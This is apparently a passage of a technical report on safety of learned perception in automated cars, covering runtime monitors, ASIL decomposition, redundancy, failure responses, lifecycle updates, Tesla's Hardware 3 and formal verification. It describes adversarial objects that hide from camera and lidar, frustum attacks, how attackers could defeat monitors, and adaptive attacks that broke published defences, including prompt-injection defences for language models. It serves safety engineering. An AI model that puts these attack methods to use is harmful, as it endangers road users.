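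Other monitors examine values computed inside the detector. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses them to predict when a lidar detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. It summarises the values with simple statistics such as the average and the maximum, and a second network evaluates these statistics over four successive lidar scans. The second network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Calculating the statistics adds less than a millisecond, but that was measured on a powerful desktop graphics card.

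The researchers scored each monitor by how often it rates a random scan with a missed object as more suspicious than a random scan without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The distance to the 50 most similar normal scans, a measure of unfamiliarity, scored 0.617. TRIM scored 0.704 with four scans and 0.686 with one. The detector's confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance, probably because scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top confidence scores.

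These scores lead to many false alarms. The detector had missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test scans. When set to catch half of these, TRIM raised a false alarm on 23.9% of the other scans, which gave about 1,220 false alarms and 459 correct ones in 50 minutes of driving. When set to catch 95%, it raised a false alarm on 75.9% of the other scans, so only 18% of its alarms were correct, compared with 15% for alarms raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supporting signal, which is reasonable, but it raises too many false alarms to be allowed to apply the brakes.

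### FAME and formally specified monitors

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). It targets silent failures, which are confident but wrong outputs without any error message. Engineers first write a safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured values may change over time. One example is

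G((distance < 30 m ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1 s](confidence > 0.8)).

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated interval". The rule therefore requires the detector to reach a confidence above 0.8 within a tenth of a second for any pedestrian closer than 30 metres. Engineers then try to provoke violations in simulation with sensor faults, rain and glare, and adjust the thresholds. Software generates the monitor's code from the finished rule. In the car, the monitor reads the detector's outputs and triggers a prepared reaction if they violate the rule. Engineers can later use the recorded violations to retrain the detector or improve the rule.

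Yang and Wang tested FAME with the detector YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA. Their rule required a confidence above 0.8 for any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead in at least 90% of images, or 18 in a window of 20. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the confidence fell to 0.6 for three images, which triggered an alarm. In another, glare from a low sun caused the detector to lose a pedestrian for 12 images.

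In 100 difficult runs, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. It used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time and less than 1 megabyte of memory.

Such monitors are attractive because they add little overhead, but the detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checked, so one would expect a high rate. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but a car on the road has no independent record of who is a real pedestrian. The original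 rule also cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector never reports; doing so requires another source of information, such as a second sensor.

### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), both elements must be able to satisfy the original requirement and be sufficiently independent. If QM counts as 0 and the levels A to D as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the old one. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become two requirements at ASIL B, or one at ASIL D and one at QM.

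The second option works for learned components only if a separate safety path can avoid the hazard without them. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a normal driving path at QM next to a reduced safety path at ASIL D. The neural network could go into the normal path, where the standard imposes few requirements on it.

Yang and Wang suggest pairing a learned component that performs an ASIL D function with a FAME monitor developed to ASIL B. This conflicts with Werling and colleagues' reading of the standard. They point out that each channel has to meet the original requirement by itself, which a perception channel that sometimes misses objects cannot do. They conclude that every channel must keep the original ASIL, even in a redundant system. The FAME monitor also cannot detect pedestrians, so it can serve as a safety mechanism that detects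 some of the network's failures, but not as a redundant replacement for the network.

Independence is also hard to achieve on a shared chip. *Security First, Safety Next* (2025) explains that software with different ASILs must be isolated in both memory and time, and that competition for caches, main memory and data connections makes this hard. A monitor that shares a processor with the detector could be delayed by the same flood of false objects it is supposed to report.

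### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose two channels each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a common cause that affects both channels at once. With p for the miss rate of one channel, the probability that both miss is approximately

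βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

With a common-cause share of only 1%, the pair's joint miss rate is eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence. At that share and above, nearly all joint misses come from the common cause.

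Werling and colleagues give a similar example with three sensors and a two-out-of-three vote. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the authors estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors are independent, the vote fails in about 11 of a million encounters. Demonstrating this rate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the calculation reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

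This saving depends on the sensors' misses being independent. If 1% of an average sensor's misses affected all three sensors at once, they would add about 20 failures per million encounters and almost triple the total. A test with 1,000 encounters would almost certainly not reveal them.

Common causes of failure are easy to find. Werling and colleagues note that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detections coincide with long braking distances. Their full analysis therefore explicitly models shared influences such as speed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software faults that freeze or delay the data before the comparison. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found correlated errors even between neural networks that used different data, though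 it did not test camera, lidar and radar against one another.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects that both sensors fail to detect. They started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and altered its shape, because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of lidar points, whereas stickers change only colour, which hardly affects lidar. They simulated both sensors and used the gradient to find a shape that both networks missed. The result looked like a slightly damaged cone.

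In tests on recorded driving scenes, the objects deceived the perception systems of Apollo and Autoware in more than 91% of cases. In about 75% of cases, they also deceived a system they were not designed to attack. A real lidar on a car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 scans. In a miniature setup, camera and lidar together failed to detect it at 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

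Camera and lidar channels that jointly miss one ordinary object in a million can therefore miss this adversarial object almost every time. However, the attacker needs full knowledge of the perception system, and the object has to deceive only camera and lidar, so a separate radar channel might still detect it. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object designed to deceive all three sensors, with smooth metal that deflects radar waves, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective surfaces for the lidar.

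Other attackers make false data pass the comparison between sensors. A 2026 review by Khan, Islam and Hasan, also titled *SoK*, describes "frustum attacks", which add false lidar points consistent with the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so false points behind a real car, along the same line of sight, can match the image while making the car seem farther away.

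The tests of FAME and TRIM did not include attackers. An attacker who knows FAME's rule could aim for a steady, confident wrong label, like those in the two failures FAME missed. An attacker who prepares for a monitor may defeat it, as with the simple image filters, so a carmaker should not count a monitor's detection rate for accidental failures as protection against attacks.

### What the car does after an alarm

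When a driver-assistance function fails, the car can often switch it off and leave the driving to the human. An automated car has to keep driving safely for at least a short time after a failure. It can prompt the driver to take over, slow down, or stop in the safest place it can reach, which is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Handing over to the driver suits problems that develop slowly, such as increasing rain. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time and must remain safe throughout. A handover therefore cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

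Reducing speed helps when the sensors still work but over a shorter range. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 120 km/h must detect a stationary obstacle at least 86 metres away. At 80 km/h, 42 metres is enough. The car can slow down gently, so this response suits an uncertain alarm.

The last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the hard shoulder (*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A car that brakes from 60 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 5.6 seconds and 46 metres to stop, and longer if it first has to change lanes. It still needs perception during that time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore combines several AI models and a voter with a separate fallback path that uses no AI. Steering and brakes need backups too, and the logic that switches to the backups can also fail.

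### False alarms as a hazard

A monitor that can brake hard can also do so when there is no need. In the motorway example from the hazard analysis, unintended emergency braking was an ASIL D hazard, so even a simple checker with full control of the brakes has to meet that requirement. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to stop the car.

How engineers combine channels affects both missed obstacles and false braking. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles, but the false alarms of both channels add up. If both must agree, false braking becomes rare, but a miss by either channel prevents braking. A two-out-of-three vote tolerates a miss or a false alarm by one channel, which is why Werling and colleagues favour it.

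Small tests provide little information about rare false alarms. FAME raised none in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours would cause 1,000 unnecessary reactions a day in a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 1,000 hours, testers would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

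Waiting for repeated detections avoids some false alarms but delays braking. Werling and colleagues faced this conflict in an example where a vehicle from the next lane partly blocks the car's path. In their simulation, the risk was about ten times the limit, mainly because the car detected the obstacle too late at higher speeds. Shortening the confirmation time would have caused more false braking, and lowering the top speed would have made the function much less useful, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

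## Keeping a learned component safe over the life of the car

A carmaker chooses a perception model, its monitors and the computer that runs it before selling the first car, and drivers may still depend on them twenty years later. By then, attackers will have new methods, roads will have changed and parts will have worn out. Updates can counter much of this, but each one can introduce errors.

### How long cars stay in use

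Carmakers typically take two to four years to develop a new model, so the computer in a new car is already an older design. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, reports in *Vehicles on European Roads* (2026) that the average car in the EU was 12.7 years old in 2024. National averages ranged from 8.2 years in Luxembourg to 17.8 in Greece. In the United States, the average vehicle was 12.9 years old in 2026, according to figures from the Auto Care Association, a trade body, cited in Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years*.

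These are the ages of cars still in use, and cars are older when their owners scrap them. The European Parliamentary Research Service puts the average lifetime at 14 to 20 years. *Lifespans of passenger cars in Europe* (Held, Rosat and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 18.1 years in Western Europe and 28.4 in Eastern Europe, because many used cars move east. In the United States, owners scrap 4.5% of the fleet each year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). In a fleet of constant size, that would mean an average life of about 22 years (1/0.045).

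Promises of software support are vague. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a procedure for telling customers when security support ends, but it sets no minimum period. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires at least five years of support for most connected products, but it exempts type-approved cars, which have their own rules.

Chip makers are more specific: NXP, for example, promises to supply many of its automotive chips for at least 15 years from launch. If a carmaker selects such a chip two years after launch, develops the car for three years and builds it for seven, the last cars leave the factory 12 years after the chip's launch. That leaves only three years of guaranteed chip supply for spare parts.

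Researchers develop new attacks in less time than any of these periods. The average American car dates from about 2013, the year Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples for deep neural networks. Attacks using stop-sign stickers, tracker hijacking and printed commands for vision-language models have all appeared since then. A car sold in 2026 and scrapped at 18 will be exposed to new attacks until 2044.

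### New attacks on an unchanged model

The best known attack on a model can only improve over the life of the car, even though the model's weights do not deteriorate with age. Defences have often failed quickly against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted for its upcoming meeting. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, by replacing the obstructed part of the calculation with a smooth approximation or by averaging over the defence's random choices.

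Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry circumvented 13 defences, most of them less than two years old, even though the inventors of each had tried to evaluate it properly. They had to tailor an attack to each defence because no single method worked against all of them.

Researchers have continued to break published defences. In May 2024, the month a major security conference presented a defence called Sabre, Carlini found an error in its evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate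 above 90% for most of the 12. A car with a vision-language model would need this kind of defence against printed commands.

Some defences have lasted. The two that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, and later attacks have typically reduced the measured robustness of carefully trained networks by only a few percentage points. A certificate from randomised smoothing remains valid because it rests on a proof. However, these methods also lose the most accuracy or need the most computing time in a car.

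The re-evaluations were digital tests in which the attacker knew the model. Most published sign attacks failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. But an attacker has the car's whole life to extract the model and try again, and automation may make finding a working attack easier. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues built a language-model agent that broke 75% of simplified practice defences and 13% of real ones from research papers, and language models have improved greatly since. A carmaker should therefore assume that it will have to replace any inexpensive software defence, probably several times.

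### Roads that no longer match the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen suddenly, as when Germany introduced several new traffic signs in 2020, including one that forbids drivers to overtake bicycles and motorcycles. A sign classifier with a fixed list of classes has no correct class for a new sign, so it must either reject the sign or assign it to an existing class, such as the general ban on overtaking.

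That mistake would do little harm. In September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on most streets with street lighting from 30 to 20 mph. This change was more serious because most of the streets looked the same as before. Even if its camera works correctly, a car that still uses the old default will travel at 30 mph, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at 20 mph.

New kinds of vehicle can cause errors in the software that uses a detector's output. Rental e-scooters spread through cities from about 2018, and a detector trained earlier may label the upright rider as a pedestrian. The car still detects a person, but the software that predicts movement might assume a walking speed of 5 km/h, or 2.8 metres in two seconds. At 20 km/h, the scooter covers 11 metres in that time and may already be in the car's path.

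Familiar vehicles change too. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang, Chen and colleagues found that lidar-based detectors trained in one country became much less accurate in another, largely because the cars there were a different size. The campaign group Transport & Environment has calculated that new cars in Europe grow about one centimetre wider every two years. Over 15 years that adds 7 or 8 centimetres, which is probably much less than the difference between the German and American cars, so occasional retraining should be enough to correct for it.

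A car may also be resold in another country. Interia's *Polski park samochodów wciąż się starzeje. Mamy nowy rekord* reports that Poland imported 855,587 used cars in 2025, with an average age of 12.5 years. A perception model validated for German roads may thus have to handle Polish signs and road markings for the car's last decade, when software support may have ended. Carmakers could treat export as a foreseeable change of operational design domain and check a car's location before they enable a function there.

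### Wear in sensors and memory

A camera can lose accuracy without any visible damage. If a mechanic replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera behind it turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres to one side of its true position, a quarter of the width of a 3.5-metre lane. Recalibration corrects the error, if the workshop does it or the car can do it while driving. Scratches are harder to correct because they remove information from the image.

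Flash memory, which stores software when the power is off, wears out a little each time the computer writes to it. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 135,000 older cars in the United States because a flash chip in the central display computer was failing after five or six years. When the chip failed, drivers lost the reversing camera's picture. The driving computer is separate, but if it records scenes for retraining, it also wears out its flash memory.

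The Tesla chips could withstand about 3,000 complete rewrites. A 64-gigabyte chip with that limit could have 192 terabytes written to it. Recording 50 megabytes a second during an hour of driving each day would reach that total in about three years. Saving only 1% of the data would remove the problem, so the recording software should have a fixed limit on how much it writes each day.

Working memory is difficult to assess for a different reason. Protection against Rowhammer depends on knowing how many accesses to neighbouring rows it takes to flip a bit. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, measured this threshold repeatedly on 160 DDR4 chips and four high-bandwidth memory chips from three manufacturers. It changed unpredictably, and a row's highest value could be 3.5 times its lowest. The lowest value sometimes appeared only after more than 90,000 measurements,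 and measuring every row in a single memory bank that often would take about 29 days.

A factory test can therefore overestimate how much access a row withstands, and a protection set to that value may fail later. A safety margin helps but slows the computer. In simulations, one protection method slowed the system by 5.9% with a 10% margin and by 45% with a 50% margin. The researchers suggest combining a margin with error-correcting memory. The threshold varied within seconds, so these experiments do not measure ageing. They also did not cover the low-power memory common in cars. How the threshold changes over fifteen years of heat and vibration is an open question.

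### Expired cryptography and missing suppliers

Secure boot and signed updates depend on cryptography that may not stay secure for the life of the car. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the digital signatures in common use today. In a 2024 draft, the US standards institute NIST proposed to stop allowing these signatures after 2035, when a car sold in 2026 would be nine years old.

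Replacing the signature method is easy in ordinary software but may be impossible in the first piece of start-up code, which manufacturers often fix permanently in the chip. The new signatures are also longer, at 3,309 bytes for a common variant of the NIST standard ML-DSA, compared with 64 for a widely used elliptic-curve signature. The extra length is negligible in a two-gigabyte model update but could be a burden for short messages between controllers.

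Updates also need a data connection and a company to send them. When American mobile operators switched off their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their built-in data connection, and some also lost automatic emergency calling. The company that sends the updates can fail while its cars are still new. The electric-car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about a year after it delivered its first cars. If a carmaker buys its perception model from a supplier, that supplier could also fail, and the carmaker could not retrain the model without the training data and tools.

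### How an update reaches the car

An update begins with field monitoring. Cars can save short recordings when the camera disagrees with the map, when a monitor raises an alarm or when the driver overrides the system. If each car in a fleet of a million saved one 10-megabyte recording a month, the fleet would produce 10 terabytes of data a month. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, also requires carmakers to monitor for attacks. Carmakers need to check the recordings before using them, because someone could display altered signs to passing cars, hoping the carmaker will add them to its training data.

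Engineers then label the useful scenes and retrain the model. They have to mix new scenes with old ones, since a network retrained only on e-scooters and new signs can lose accuracy on everything else. If the model relies on adversarial training, they must also repeat that with the latest attacks.

Regression testing then checks whether the new model still handles what the old one could. Testers have to run the compressed version that will be used in the car, on every type of computer in the fleet and at the highest expected temperature. They also have to retest the surrounding safety mechanisms. For example, a retrained detector might report a confidence of 0.75 for pedestrians where the old one reported 0.85. The detections would be just as accurate, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would now raise constant alarms. A monitor that reads the detector's internal values may also have to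 be retrained.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. The carmaker needs a certified software update management system, a set of processes for planning, documenting and protecting updates. For each update, it must identify the affected vehicles, check compatibility and determine whether the change affects a function covered by the vehicle's approval. If so, the approval authority may need to extend the approval before the update is released. Identification numbers called RXSWINs link the approved functions to particular software versions.

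ISO 24089, published in 2023, describes the corresponding engineering work. It covers the company's processes, the servers, the vehicle's ability to receive software, and the preparation of each update campaign. Neither document specifies how accurate a retrained network must be.

The carmaker signs the finished package, including the weights, and the car checks the signature before installing it. Regulation 156 requires the car to have enough power to complete the update and to install it only when doing so is safe. A cautious carmaker first sends the update to a small group of cars. If a new fault affects one car in 10,000 each week, a one-week trial with 1,000 cars has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, compared with 95% for 30,000 cars.

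If installation fails, the regulation requires the car to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The usual design keeps two copies of the software in separate storage areas, so the old model remains available while the car installs the new one.

Rollback conflicts with security, because an attacker might force the car back to a model with a known weakness. Cars therefore often store a counter that prevents them from accepting old versions. The carmaker can leave the counter unchanged during a short trial period and raise it once the new model has proved reliable. If the new model is later found to be faulty, the carmaker has to sign the old weights again under a new version number or switch the car to a restricted mode.

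### Better on average and worse on familiar cases

A new model's errors are rarely a subset of the old model's errors. If the old model made E errors on a test set, and the new one corrects F of them but makes R errors on cases that the old one handled, the new total is

E − F + R.

Suppose the old model misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 400. The update could have corrected 250 errors and introduced 150 new ones. Among the 200 wheelchair users in the same test, it might have corrected 4 errors and introduced 24, raising the number missed from 10 to 30. The overall miss rate would then fall from 5% to 4%, while the rate for wheelchair users would rise from 5% to 15%.

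Testers can find new errors in rare groups only if they examine those groups separately, and each group provides little evidence. If a group contains 60 examples and the new model makes no new errors on them, the true rate of new errors could still be almost 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without a new error.

In experiments published in 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together if it introduces errors where the person had learned to trust the system. For example, someone who has driven for three years with a car that always slows at a certain junction may stop watching for the junction, and may not react in time if an update causes the car to miss it.

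Training can make an updated model less likely to misclassify examples that the old model got right. Sijie Yan and colleagues (2021) did this by giving those examples extra weight. The method may reduce the average improvement. That seems acceptable for a safety function, since a carmaker can defend a small improvement without new failures more easily than a larger one that leaves some road users worse off.

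### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla is the best-documented case of a fleet whose software outgrew its computer. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that the company installed equipment called Hardware 3 in its cars from early 2019 to early 2023. It told buyers that these cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving and charged up to $15,000 for the software package, Electrek (2026) reports. The package, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), still requires the driver to supervise.

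On Tesla's earnings call of 22 April 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026) quotes him as calling memory bandwidth "the choke point", because Hardware 3 has only an eighth as much as its successor.

Bandwidth limits how often a computer can read a model's weights. If a model used all of Hardware 4's bandwidth to process 36 images a second, it would process only 4.5 a second on Hardware 3. A tracker that needs six detections in a row would then take 1.1 seconds after the first detection to get the other five, which is longer than the 0.93 seconds within which braking had to begin in the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

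At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk added that the gap was "only supposed to be a 3x difference" and blamed a bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026). With a threefold gap, the same model would have run at 12 images a second. If Musk's account is right, carmakers need to measure a chip's usable bandwidth under a realistic load before they count on spare capacity.

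In the second half of July 2026, Tesla began distributing v14 Lite, a smaller, distilled version of its software for the older cars. Some owners then reported that their cars' computers overheated. Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers To Overheat* (5 August) gives 102 °C as the highest reported temperature. Above 90 °C, the system disengages FSD and locks it until the computer has cooled. A few owners said they needed a new computer.

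These reports are anecdotal, and nobody has confirmed a cause. Many other owners said their cars worked normally, and Tesla did not respond to Stumpf's request for comment. Between three and four million cars have this hardware, so some computers would fail in any given month even without an update. The update also came in midsummer. Evidence of a link would require temperatures from the same cars before and after the update, in similar weather and with similar use.

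The forced disengagement is a sensible safety mechanism in a supervised car, but an automated car would have to reduce its computing load or stop safely well before reaching the limit. An update that raises the chip's temperature could make an automated car's emergency stops more frequent, even if the new model detects objects better.

Tesla has not settled on a remedy for Hardware 3 owners. In April, Musk offered discounted trade-ins and spoke of replacing the computer and all cameras in "micro factories" in large cities (Electrek, 2026). In October, Tesla skipped a highly ranked shareholder question about a free upgrade, according to Lambert (2026). In December, Musk agreed that owners could transfer their software package to a new car at a discount, but gave no amount, date or conditions.

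### When the computer cannot run the next model

A carmaker whose installed computer can no longer run a sufficiently safe model has four main options:

| Option | When the carmaker must prepare it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computing capacity | Before production | Future demand is hard to predict |
| Replaceable computer | Before production | Cost, workshop time and new approval work |
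| Smaller operational design domain | Preferably before sale | Attackers can act within the remaining domain |
| Switching the function off | Preferably before sale | Loss of the function's safety benefit |

Spare computing capacity runs out quickly unless demand grows slowly. If the computing needs of successive models grow by 20% a year, a computer with 50% more capacity than the first model needs is full after little more than two years. To last 15 years, it would need more than 15 times the capacity the first model needs. At 10% growth, about four times would be enough. Tesla's plans suggest that the required capacity is hard to estimate. Electrek counts three revisions in roughly two years of the successor to Hardware 3, even though Tesla already describes that successor as good enough for unsupervised driving.

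Reserving spare capacity is more realistic for a function with a fixed task. An emergency-braking model needs room for retraining, stronger monitors and perhaps a somewhat larger network, but an automated-driving system tends to take on new tasks with each version.

A replaceable computer avoids the need to predict demand, but the new part must fit the old car's power supply, cooling, connectors and sensors. Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't*, published in August 2026, describes how Mike Gapinski, a Polish hacker, installed a Hardware 4 computer in a 2022 Model 3. He needed different cameras, adapters and some software changes, but he could keep the camera wiring. The car drove, although it still reported some error codes.

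One working car shows that replacement is technically possible, but it is weak evidence about safety, since an approved conversion would also need testing for crash damage, heat, electromagnetic interference and every combination of sensors. If each conversion took three hours, converting four million cars would take 12 million hours, or about a year's work for 7,000 technicians.

Reducing the operational design domain needs no new parts. A carmaker might limit an ageing system to dry motorways in daylight, or lower its maximum speed so that it only needs to detect obstacles at shorter range. This works well against worn cameras and gradual distribution shift, as long as the car can reliably recognise when it is leaving the permitted conditions. It gives less protection against an attacker, who can place a harmful pattern where the system is still allowed to operate.

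Switching a function off prevents false outputs but also removes the function's protection. The loss is modest for automatic speed adaptation, because the driver can take over the task, but it can be greater for emergency braking. Suppose emergency braking prevents 50 serious collisions a year in a fleet, and a newly published attack is likely to cause two. Switching it off would do far more harm than the attack. EU rules also require emergency braking in new cars, so a carmaker could not remove it without involving the approval authority.

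The best choice can therefore differ between functions on the same computer. Removing automated driving or speed adaptation from an old car may free enough computing capacity for a larger emergency-braking model and its monitors. Emergency braking, which protects pedestrians, could then stay up to date, but drivers would lose convenience they paid for. They would have a claim to compensation if the carmaker had promised longer support.

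## Evidence, safety cases and vehicle approval

A carmaker needs evidence that the learned components are safe enough before it can sell a car or send a retrained model to cars already on the road. Test drives, the most obvious source, can prove little about rare failures, as simple statistics show.

### What failure-free driving proves

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

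p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For random hardware faults at ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target rate of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing by driving alone that a system meets the same rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 82 years for a thousand test cars that each drive ten hours a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, or 130 years. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap".

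Customers' cars collect hours much faster. A million cars that each drive an hour a day reach 300 million hours in 300 days, but only after the carmaker has sold them. The count also restarts with every new version of the model. With an update every 90 days, each version collects 90 million hours, which supports a claim of no more than one failure in 30 million hours. The claim also depends on the carmaker noticing every failure, but a car may keep no record of failing to detect a pedestrian who jumped aside.

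Even 300 million hours of testing would reveal little about attacks. Like the hardware failure rates in ISO 26262, the measured rate covers only failures that happen by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the worst case. A printed pattern that hides pedestrians may never arise in ordinary traffic, and so add nothing to the measured rate, but it could appear on the road every day once someone publishes it.

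The rule of three still applies to a single, fixed attack. If testers try one printed pattern in 60 independent approaches and the attack never succeeds, its success rate under those conditions is below about 5%. This result does not apply to other patterns. A few failed runs are also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues ran each attack three times against their commercial cars, and three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

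### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof. The usual property is local robustness. For a given image x with the correct class y, the tool tries to prove that

f_y(x + δ) > f_j(x + δ) for every other class j and every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f_j is the network's score for class j. A successful proof covers every possible change within the bound, including those that no attacker has yet thought of.

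Most tools work with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and another computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The output is the first minus the second, and the network reports a pedestrian if it exceeds 0.25. From the two ranges alone, the output could be as low as 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the tool cannot prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. The output actually equals 2x₂, so it is never below 0.4, but the tool misses this because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

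The tool can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the problem. If it treats x₁ below 0.6 and x₁ above 0.6 as separate cases, the lowest possible output in each is 0.3, and the proof succeeds. Real networks need many more splits. They contain neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each neuron whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases. With 300 such neurons, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though good tools can rule out most of them in groups.

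In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, engineers could write rules for large regions of the input space, such as which advice the network must give when another aircraft is far away. Verification tools have improved greatly since then, and their annual competition now includes image classifiers with millions of weights. The images are typically no more than 64 pixels wide, and the permitted changes are about one brightness step in 255. The competition has also included a few simplified object detectors.

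A car's perception model is much harder to verify. A camera image with 3 million pixel values has about 240 times as many inputs as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. A 50 by 50 pixel sticker contains 7,500 values that can each take any brightness, and the calculated ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks but requires too much computation for braking decisions. A proof also has to cover the compressed network that runs in the car, because rounding can change the result.

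The larger obstacle is the missing specification that Salay and colleagues described. Local robustness means that the network gives the same answer for all images close to x. Somebody still has to supply the correct answer for x, so no tool can prove that a detector finds all pedestrians. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states that for most types of AI, formal methods cannot determine whether a model meets its safety requirements. That is fair for perception but too broad for small networks with measurable inputs. In a car, formal proofs are most useful for the simple functions around the detector, such as a voter or a limit on the steering force.

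### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle in a battery estimator

Since neither testing nor proof is sufficient, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a lifecycle in which each step contributes part of the evidence. Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied it to a learned component that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. The example is simpler than pedestrian detection because charge can be measured and the estimator needs no camera.

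The first step is to decide which standard covers which part. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and the AI system that contains it. ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function, the conventional parts, and any code that contains no model but prepares the model's inputs or processes its outputs.

Engineers then derive safety requirements for the AI system from the hazards of the vehicle function. If the charge estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging a battery that is already full. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. A suitable requirement might be that the estimate never falls more than five percentage points below the true charge. If the model cannot meet this requirement, engineers change the system around it, for example by restricting the conditions in which the model may operate.

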